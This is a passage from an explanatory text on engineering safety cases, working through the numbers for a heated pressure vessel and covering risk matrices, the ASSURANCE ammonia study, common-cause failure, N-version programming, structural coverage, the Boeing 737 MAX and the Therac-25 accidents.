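Krisper repeats an example from Cox's earlier work, using the US military's risk matrix. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The matrix classes both leaks as frequent but each one-ounce spill as negligible, so it rates the first leak medium and the second high. Yet the first leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The ranking is wrong if damage is proportional to the total amount spilled, but it may not be, because an ounce of fuel may evaporate before it harms anything.

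Defenders of the matrix claim less for it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, it quickly shows the most significant issues so that people can concentrate on them. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or severity by a fixed factor. Krisper criticises the car makers' practice of adding ranks because ranks are only labels. Logarithmic scales partly answer this criticism, because if each step stands for the same multiple, adding the steps is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

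*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. A matrix was not always better than a short paragraph of text. Comprehension improved when the labels on a scale showed the true size of the steps, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. In the first experiment, members of the public judged imaginary flood risks, so the results may not carry over to safety engineers. Clearer labels can't correct a matrix that ranks hazards in the wrong order.

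A risk matrix is adequate for a first sorting of the hazard log but a poor basis for deciding that a serious hazard needs no further work. An analyst who accepts Cox's criticism would calculate the risk instead, which requires reliable numbers.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, the European Union's ASSURANCE project had seven teams analyse the same ammonia store. The teams included Britain's HSE and the Dutch research institute TNO. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of up to 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and places to load and unload ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, made one joint visit and could put questions to the staff. Each team identified hazards in its own way, and then all seven analysed a common set of accidents. Six estimated how often each accident would happen per year, while the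 seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong to cause it.

Lauridsen and colleagues compared the results and found that some estimates differed by a factor of more than 10,000. They traced much of the difference to misunderstandings about the plant. For one pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and only some had accounted for how rarely it was used. The teams therefore agreed on common lengths and operating hours and recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change, for five of the eleven accidents.

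| Accident | First estimates | After agreeing on assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Pressurised storage tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |

Agreeing on the facts almost eliminated the teams' disagreement about the pipe, but barely reduced it for the unloading arms or the storage tank. For the truck's arm, one team had split the accident into four possible causes, found published failure data for only one, and guessed figures for the other three, which then dominated its estimate. Other differences arose because teams used different databases or chose different numbers from the same one. Except for the truck's arm, the report describes the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude.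 This understates the spread, since in the report's own figures the estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart, and the estimates for only seven of the eleven accidents ended up within a factor of 100 of each other.

The storage tank is the closest match to the heated vessel. Six teams estimated how often such a tank would rupture, and their figures ranged from 0.5 to 13 in a million per year. The tank would have met the vessel's target of 5 in a million by five teams' estimates but not by the sixth's.

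The six teams agreed much better on which accidents were more likely. All of them ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last or nearly last, but the team that counted barriers ranked it among the most likely, because only one or two things had to go wrong. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, which ignored how good each barrier was. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the vessel's fault tree, since a list of three-event cut sets does not show that one of the events happens every month.

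The disagreements were large enough to affect planning decisions. For a new plant, Dutch planners need to know the distance at which the risk to a permanent resident falls to 1 in a million a year. The teams that produced comparable figures estimated average distances around the site ranging from 820 to 1,676 metres.

The exercise may exaggerate the problem, because a real analyst can usually go back to the plant and measure a pipe. But the teams were experienced, and the spread after the recalculation reflects differences in judgement that a visit would not remove. Analysts' own error margins don't give enough warning of this spread either. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which the error ranges that individual teams stated were significantly narrower than the differences between teams.

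### Working with uncertain numbers

One response is to choose deliberately pessimistic ("conservative") values, as the vessel's calculation does by assuming that every rupture kills someone. But the margins multiply. If the designers overstate both the controller's failure rate and the relief valve's PFD by a factor of three, the trip has to be nine times better than necessary, which moves it into SIL 3. Pessimism about one hazard can also divert money from a worse one whose analysts were more realistic.

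Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers matter. The analyst changes one input at a time and checks whether the conclusion survives:

| Change | Ruptures per year without the trip | Highest acceptable PFD for the trip | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.005 | 2 |
| The controller fails once a year | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| The relief valve's PFD is 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| Someone is near the vessel only 10% of the time | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 |

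A tenfold change in any of these inputs changes the grade, and the ASSURANCE teams' estimates often differed by more than that. The owner could pay for a SIL 3 trip or spend the money to find out how often such controllers and valves really fail. The last row needs particular care because people gather round a machine when it misbehaves, so someone who is usually elsewhere may well be standing beside the vessel when it ruptures.

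The aviation approach bases the acceptable likelihood of a failure condition on its severity, without estimating its initial likelihood. If a failure condition would be catastrophic, the manufacturer has to make it extremely rare, however unlikely it already seems. This is attractive for software, where nobody has a credible failure rate to start from. But severity can be uncertain too, especially when it depends on what a person does next.

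### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an older airliner, with larger engines in redesigned housings. During development, Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a software function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When the angle became too steep in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

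MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) reports that Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not, including up to the limit of its authority. Boeing classified this hazard in normal flight as "major", meaning that it could reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload. It kept that classification in 2016, after changing how MCAS worked at low speeds.

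The classification was based on Boeing's assumptions that the pilots would easily notice the movement, counter it at once with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models.

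Boeing also had pilots test the hazard in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate any cause of the movement, such as a faulty angle sensor. On the real aircraft, a faulty sensor would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, none of which the pilots experienced in the simulator.

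On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's column began to shake at take-off. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started pushing the nose down. It paused while the flaps were out again, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

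On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. They too countered several movements before the captain switched off the stabiliser motor. He then switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again and left it off. The procedure worked, but Boeing had assumed that a crew would follow it immediately, and this crew did not.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 59 degrees above the right one. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them after the second MCAS movement. By then the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric motor moved the stabiliser again, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground.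 All 157 people on board died.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple warnings on the pilots. It called on the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider every warning that might accompany such a fault, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and it accepted that pilots' training and experience can also affect how they respond. But none of the three crews that faced the fault responded as the safety assessment had assumed.

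The classification determined how strict the requirements would be. The usual limit for a major condition is 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic one. American rules also prohibit a design in which any single failure can have catastrophic results. If Boeing had classified unwanted activation as catastrophic, it could hardly have let MCAS depend on one sensor. Before the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too steep.

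Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests focused on the pilots' response regardless of the cause. Ignoring the cause is reasonable when testing a mechanical protection such as the vessel's relief valve. But a person reacts to everything they see and hear, and what they see and hear depends heavily on the cause.

The vessel's designers could make the same mistake by assuming that the operator will notice rising pressure and turn off the heat nine times out of ten. On that assumption, the trip would need a PFD of only 0.05, and a cheaper SIL 1 device would do. But if the pressure is rising because the controller's sensor reads low, the operator's screen will also read low and hide the rise.

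## Reducing the risk and keeping protections independent

Any of the vessel's protections can fail, so its maker has to show premise 4, that together they still keep ruptures below the target of 5 in a million a year. The arithmetic is easy if the protections fail independently, so most of the work is finding out whether they do.

### The order of preference

The US Department of Defense lists five kinds of mitigation "in order of decreasing effectiveness". Designers start at the top of the list and move down when an option is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough.

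| Kind of mitigation | Example for the vessel | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Run the process in an open tank | Nobody will later seal the tank |
| Change the design | Fit a weaker heater or a thicker wall | The heat and strength calculations are right |
| Add protective features or devices | Trip, relief valve | The devices will work when needed, years after installation |
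| Warn people | Alarm at 9 bar | The alarm will sound, and someone will understand it and act in time |
| Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Rule that the operator checks the gauge every ten minutes | People will follow the rule every time |

Each step down the hierarchy of controls adds something that has to go right. Pressure cannot burst an open tank, even if the electronics fail. A trip has to work when needed, an alarm also needs a person to respond, and a rule needs that person to act without a prompt. The evidence also gets weaker, because engineers can test hundreds of relief valves on a bench but can't test how an operator will behave on a night shift ten years from now.

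A rupture could kill, so the department would class it as catastrophic. For such hazards it advises against relying only on the last kind of mitigation. It also forbids analysts from recording a hazard as eliminated because of a warning, training or protective equipment.

The order guides designers on where to look first, but they still have to estimate how much each option reduces the risk. An open tank, for example, would remove the danger of a rupture but release vapour into the room all day. If the vapour is poisonous, a closed vessel with a good relief valve may be safer.

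### Safe states, interlocks and layers

The vessel's designers can wire the trip's switch like the fail-safe conveyor's, so that it stays closed only while a current holds it. Many failures will then put the vessel in its safe state. Welded contacts are an exception because they stay closed without current.

The trip also has to act quickly enough. If the heater at full power raises the pressure by half a bar a minute, the pressure takes four minutes to climb from 10 bar to 12. In that time the sensor has to respond, the switch has to open, and the heater has to cool enough to stop the rise.

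An interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. The vessel's HAZOP found that someone might leave a cap on the relief pipe after maintenance. The designers could use a single key to unlock the cap and switch on the heater, with a lock that releases the key only when the cap is off. The technician then cannot run the heater with the pipe capped, unless somebody has copied the key.

Engineers use the term "layers of protection" for a series of protections like the vessel's. If the layers are independent, the rupture frequency is the rate at which the controller fails dangerously, multiplied by the PFD of each layer. A device counts as a layer only if it can prevent the loss by itself and in time, and still works after the failure that created the danger. An alarm that takes its reading from the controller's sensor does not meet the last condition, because a falsely low reading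 would keep the alarm silent.

Independent protections can also reduce the work of checking software. For software that could cause a death, the Department of Defense normally requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth testing. The team can omit the code analysis only if the software cannot complete a dangerous command alone and each hazardous condition has several independent protections rather than just one.

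### Systems that cannot simply stop

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that each run two separately written programs and compare the results. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turns the signals red and the trains stop. The Airbus A310 cannot stop in flight, but its slats and flaps have a safe state: a disagreement disconnects the system that moves them, and backup procedures allow the crew to fly on and land.

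An aircraft's main flight controls have to keep working. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains that Airbus uses pairs of computers in which one monitors the other. If the two disagree, the pair shuts itself down and another pair takes over. A common alternative is to run three computers and follow the majority.

Keeping a system running when its programs disagree adds risk. Suppose each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, independently of the others, and that faulty programs all fail in the same way. A pair that stops on any disagreement is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, a 1% chance. Three programs that vote are unsafe if at least two are faulty, a 2.8% chance. Bishop concludes that the pair can be up to three times less risky, but this helps only where stopping is safe.

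### One trip channel or two

The vessel's trip must have a PFD of at most 0.005. Start with a single channel, consisting of one sensor, one logic unit and one switch. Suppose it develops dangerous hidden failures at a rate *λ* of one in a million per hour, and a technician tests it every year, so the interval *T* is 8,760 hours. The probability that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to about *λT* just before the next one. The average is half of that:

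PFD = *λT* / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

This meets the target, with little to spare. If the test is more than about seven weeks late, the average rises above 0.005. The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure, which it won't if the technician uses a faulty gauge.

Now add a second channel, so that either one can cut the heat. The trip fails only if both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the probability at time *t* after a test is (*λt*)<sup>2</sup>, and the average over the year is

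PFD = (*λT*)<sup>2</sup> / 3 ≈ 0.000026

Squaring the single-channel average would give 0.000019, which is too low. The technician tests both channels on the same day, so their probabilities of failure peak at the same time.

Two channels of the same make, in the same hot room, do not fail independently. Engineers often assume that a fraction *β* of each channel's failures affect both. With *β* = 0.1, the average becomes

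PFD = ((1 − *β*)*λT*)<sup>2</sup> / 3 + *βλT* / 2 ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

The result is about 18 times worse than the independent calculation and moves the trip from SIL 4 to SIL 3. The second channel is still worthwhile because it makes the trip almost ten times more dependable than one channel. But a third identical channel would lower the PFD only from 0.00046 to about 0.00044, since the shared failures would remain. Designers would gain far more by reducing *β*, for example by using different makes of sensor, separate power supplies and a different technician for each channel.

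The value of *β* is the weak point in this calculation. Two good devices seldom fail together, so few operators have enough records to measure *β*, and analysts usually estimate it from a checklist of design features. If its true value were 20%, the PFD would almost double.

A second channel also doubles the number of false trips, and an operator who is tired of them may bypass the whole system. Designers can reduce this problem by using three channels and requiring any two to agree before the heat goes off, so that one faulty channel cannot stop production. With the same *β*, the PFD is about 0.0005, almost as low as with two channels.

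### One sensor for the controller and the trip

With a single-channel trip, the controller's 0.1 failures a year and the relief valve's PFD of 0.01, the rupture frequency is

0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.01 = 0.0000044 times a year

This is just within the target of 5 in a million. Suppose someone then saves money by connecting the controller and the trip to the same pressure sensor, which sticks at a low reading 0.02 times a year. The controller keeps heating because the pressure seems too low, and the trip does nothing for the same reason. Only the relief valve is left:

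0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year

That is 2 in 10,000, or 40 times the target. The trip's PFD does not appear in the calculation, so better logic or a second switch would make no difference. An analyst could easily miss the problem by entering the sensor in the fault tree twice, as "controller's sensor reads low" and "trip's sensor reads low", and multiplying the two probabilities.

Separate sensors are the obvious remedy, but the shared gauge could undo part of the benefit. If one in fifty of these faults came from a calibration error that also affected the trip's sensor, ruptures from this cause alone would occur

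0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000004 times a year

Adding this to the original 4.4 in a million brings the total to 8.4 in a million, which is above the target again. The safety case therefore has to cover the technician's tools as well as the wiring diagram.

### Separately written programs

Duplicating a program also duplicates its mistakes, as Ariane 5 showed. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having several teams write the program separately and using the output that a majority of the versions agree on. Its strongest advocates expected separate teams to make different mistakes, which would make it very unlikely for a majority to be wrong at once.

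Knight and Leveson tested this expectation with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes.

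The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 inputs with multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed for 99% confidence.

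About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

The critics included Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, that the students who wrote them had followed no prescribed development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said their own experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

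In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, far below the published rates from UCLA. They conceded that some of the UCLA tests may have been deliberately difficult. They found no evidence that the main UCLA study had tested independence, since it counted similar faults in the code instead of simultaneous failures. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test independence in a separate experiment with 20 programs and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs, and they had never claimed that the method was useless.

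Their own figures show that voting helped. The average group of three programs failed about 0.00004 of the time, between 15 and 20 times less often than the average single program. The theory predicted a much larger benefit, with a failure rate of about 0.000001 if failures were independent.

A theoretical paper by Eckhardt and Lee, published in 1985, explains why separate work is not enough. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of them, but that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall. Independence would predict that two programs fail together on one input in a million. In fact they do so on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000. In general,

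probability that both fail = (average failure probability)<sup>2</sup> + variance of difficulty

where the variance measures how much the failure probability differs from one input to another. The two programs behave independently only if all inputs are equally hard. Littlewood and Miller later showed that if teams use different methods, and so find different inputs hard, their programs can fail together less often than independence predicts.

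Bishop gives another reason to think the anti-missile program was an unusually harsh test. The program contains many steps that combine several conditions with OR, and one true condition hides errors in the others. Errors in different programs therefore tend to become visible on the same inputs. Bishop estimates that this effect alone could make simultaneous failures ten or a hundred times more common.

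Later experiments support the critics' claim that better methods reduce shared mistakes, but no experiment has justified assuming that programs fail independently. In the NASA experiment, voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of only 4 on average, largely because programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem in similar ways. An experiment at the University of Iowa and Rockwell, with stricter rules for development and communication, achieved a factor of about 13.

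In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with programs written by AI systems. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, even though they were written in different programming languages by different companies' models. Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

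These limits matter most for aircraft, because of the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. Engineers can therefore treat separately written programs as a useful extra precaution, but cannot multiply their failure rates to show that the system meets the target.

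### Different ways of detecting the danger

Writing separate programs gives no protection against an error in their shared requirements. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. Every fault that remained came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. He suggests it may make more sense to use protections that work in different ways. Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that operate separate shutdown mechanisms, so the computers' outputs don't have to match.

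The vessel already has one such difference, because its relief valve uses a spring rather than a sensor and software. Its designers could add another by making the second trip channel measure the temperature of the heater's base. Pressure generally rises with temperature, so the channel would usually detect overheating without relying on a pressure gauge. It would also guard against the low liquid level that the HAZOP identified. But trapped air adds pressure that a temperature sensor would not detect, so the temperature channel should not replace the pressure channel.

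### Judging whether a mitigation is adequate

Reviewers have to check these choices before the maker builds the system. Tenbergen (2017), in *Hazard Relation Diagrams*, argues that they often lack the information they need, because safety analysts record the hazards in one set of documents and requirements engineers record the mitigations in another. For example, "The trip shall cut the heat at 10 bar" looks adequate until it is read with a hazard-log entry that gives "the shared pressure sensor reads low" as a cause. Reviewers who never see the two together may rely on their own opinions about the hazard.

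Tenbergen's solution is a diagram that shows each hazard with the conditions that trigger it and the requirements meant to control it. He tested the diagrams in four experiments, two with people reviewing alone and two with formal group inspections. Two of the experiments compared different groups, and two compared the same people under different conditions. He measured how objective the reviewers' reasons were, how effective and efficient their reviews were, and how confident they felt.

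He concludes that the experiments established the benefits of the diagrams. That is encouraging, but he was testing his own method, and a better review does not necessarily make a system safer. A diagram can show only the causes that analysts have found. If nobody has noticed that the controller and the trip share a sensor, their requirements will look just as independent in the diagram as in the text.

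## Showing that the software does what safety requires

Premise 5 is that the system as built satisfies its safety requirements. Even if reviewers agree that cutting the heat at 10 bar would protect the vessel, the trip installed in the plant room still has to cut the heat at that pressure. For mechanical parts, tests under a few conditions are good evidence of behaviour under the conditions in between. A relief valve that lifts at 11 bar in a cold room and in a hot one will almost certainly lift at 11 bar in a warm one. Engineers cannot assume this about software, because a program can respond very differently to two similar inputs.

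### One requirement from hazard to test

Because the pressure can climb from 10 bar to the hazardous 12 in four minutes, the designers require the trip to cut the heating within two seconds of the pressure passing 10 bar. The team then works through a series of steps, much like those in IEC's 2025 draft of its new software rules:

1. *Specification.* The engineers divide up the two seconds. The sensor gets 0.5 seconds, the software 0.5 and the switch 0.2, which leaves 0.8 in reserve. The software must command the switch to open within its half-second, and keep it open until a technician resets the trip.
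2. *Design.* The program reads the sensor ten times a second. One high reading could be electrical noise, so the program acts only after three in a row. At worst, the third comes 0.3 seconds after the pressure passes 10 bar. The program then has 0.1 seconds to respond, which makes 0.4 in all.
3. *Code.* A programmer writes the few lines that count the high readings and command the switch.
4. *Review.* A second engineer compares these lines with the design and might notice, for example, that the threshold is in the wrong unit.
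5. *Test.* The team tests the lines alone, then the whole program, then the complete trip. For the last test they raise the pressure and time the switch with a separate instrument.

The team also keeps a traceability record, which links each item to the one it supports:

| Item | Content | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Pressure exceeds 12 bar | (the hazard itself) |
| R4 | The trip cuts the heating within 2 seconds of the pressure passing 10 bar | H1 |
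| W9 | The software commands the cut within 0.5 seconds and holds it until reset | R4 |
| D3 | Ten readings a second; act on three high readings in a row | W9 |
| C17 | Lines 40 to 52 of the trip program | D3 |
| T31 | Timed tests at 9.9 and 10.1 bar | R4, W9 |

The record is most useful when something changes. Suppose that false trips annoy the operators, and a programmer raises the number of readings from 3 to 30. The program could now take more than three seconds to act, even though the change looks harmless. Anyone who follows the record from C17 back to R4 will see the conflict and know which tests to repeat. The record can also reveal lines of code that support no requirement. In that case, either a requirement is missing or the program does something that nobody has analysed for hazards.

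Timing the program in tests is not enough to show that it always responds within 0.1 seconds, because the slowest combination of events may not occur during the tests. Graydon notes in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that the aviation software standard DO-178B requires developers to check this worst-case time, although nobody can determine it beyond all doubt. Kästner (2015) replies in a mailing-list post, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, that engineers can prove an upper limit if they choose a processor with predictable timing. He was writing from AbsInt, which sells tools for such proofs.

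### Structural coverage

Even if every test passes, the tests may not have used the whole program. Structural coverage measures which parts of the code they exercised. For example, the trip's program might cut the heat when

(A or B) and C

where A means that three readings in a row have exceeded 10 bar, B that the sensor's signal is outside its valid range, and C that the technician's bypass key is off.

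Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line of code. Decision coverage requires each decision to be both true and false at least once, which takes two tests here. A tester could choose one test with high pressure and one with normal pressure, with a healthy sensor and the key off in both. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten B.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Aviation rules demand it for the most critical software. Four tests are enough for this decision:

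| Test | A: pressure high | B: signal invalid | C: key off | Cut the heat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C. With *n* conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 conditions, that is at least 21 tests instead of more than a million.

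Running only four tests can miss a dangerous error. Suppose the programmer writes "A or B, but not both" by mistake. All four tests still pass. If a short circuit then drives the sensor's signal off the top of its scale, the pressure looks high and the signal is invalid at the same time, so the trip leaves the heat on. With only three conditions, a sensible tester would run all eight combinations.

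Complete coverage also does not show that the code meets its requirements. If the programmer has mistyped the threshold as 100 bar, a tester who chooses inputs by reading the program will use 101 bar to make A true. Every test will pass and coverage will be complete, but a tester who works from the requirement will try 10.1 bar and find the error. Developers should therefore write tests from the requirements first, then use coverage to see what those tests missed. Coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement either. If nobody has asked for a cut-off at low liquid level, for example, the program will have no code for it, so coverage can be complete without it.

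### Static analysis and proof

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it. They look for general mistakes, such as dividing by zero or storing a number in a space too small to hold it. The most conservative tools report every possible mistake of the types they cover, but they also raise false alarms, because no tool can correctly determine for every program whether it contains such mistakes. These tools would not flag a threshold of 100 bar, even if it were unsafe, because it is a valid number.

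A formal proof shows that code meets a precise specification. The trip's program keeps a count, *n*, of consecutive readings above 10 bar. Each such reading adds 1 to *n*, up to a maximum of 3, and any other reading resets *n* to 0. When *n* reaches 3, the program cuts the heat.

The claim to prove is that *n* always equals the number of high readings in the current run, or 3 if the run is longer. This is true at the start, when there are no readings and *n* is 0. Suppose it is true at some point. If the next reading is low, the run ends and *n* becomes 0. If it is high, the run grows by one, and so does *n* unless it is already 3. The claim therefore stays true after every reading, and three high readings in a row always cut the heat. This proof covers every possible sequence of readings, which no set of tests could do.

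The proof still assumes that the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, works correctly, and that a reading of 10 bar means a pressure of 10 bar. If the technician's gauge reads 5 bar low, the proof remains valid, but the trip acts at an actual pressure of 15 bar.

All these methods need a specification written in advance, because a tester with no stated limit cannot tell whether a cut after three seconds is a pass or a failure. They also need code that people can read, so that a reviewer can see what lines 40 to 52 do and whether changing them will affect anything else. Engineers must also be able to connect what the program does with a requirement, or they would learn little about safety from a list of untested lines. Hand-written software makes all this possible but does not guarantee it.

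### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about a hundred times the current it used for electron treatment. A filter then evened out the dose. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. The main danger was that the strong beam might run with the turntable in the wrong position.

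An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by reusing routines from older models, and had apparently left very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

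In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. The analysts left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. They assumed that computer errors came from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, but did not justify either figure.

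A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads. These are the estimates for the six accidents:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin grafts, minor disability |
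| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 4,000 to 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April |

In Hamilton the machine stopped five times, displaying "no dose" each time, so the operator kept pressing the key to proceed. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the machine, and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed strange striped burns three months later, the hospital's physicist and his colleagues did not believe an overdose was the cause, partly because of that figure. AECL assured them that no malfunction could have caused the injury.

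The cause of the Tyler accidents came to light because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the machine's operator spent hours recreating what she had done. Leveson and Turner describe the sequence:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, when she wanted "e" for electrons.
2. The program began to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back and typed "e", all within those eight seconds.
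4. The program checked for changes only during the first part of the delay, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays.
5. A separate part of the program did use the new entry, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescription, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. In the first Tyler accident, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

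The last accident had a different cause. While the machine was setting up, the program repeatedly added 1 to a variable that could hold no number above 255. The program checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. On every 256th pass the variable returned to zero, and the program skipped the check. In Yakima the operator gave the "set" command at that moment. A static analysis tool that looked for overflowing numbers might well have caught this error in the Therac-25. The proof for the vessel's trip works only because its count stops at 3.

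But the same data-entry error was in the Therac-20, where it hurt nobody. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to practise on the machine, and a physicist traced this to the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries. The protective circuits had stopped the beam every time. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on particular bugs, since "there will always be another bug". The worse mistake was to build a machine in which a single software error could harm the patient. AECL's final corrections included a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software. The vessel's relief valve has a similar role. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

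Coding errors contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, but Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. At Warsaw, for instance, the software met its requirements, so even perfect evidence for premise 5 would not have prevented the crash.

### How much testing is enough

The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. Statistical analysis can measure how strongly such a record supports a claim of safety.

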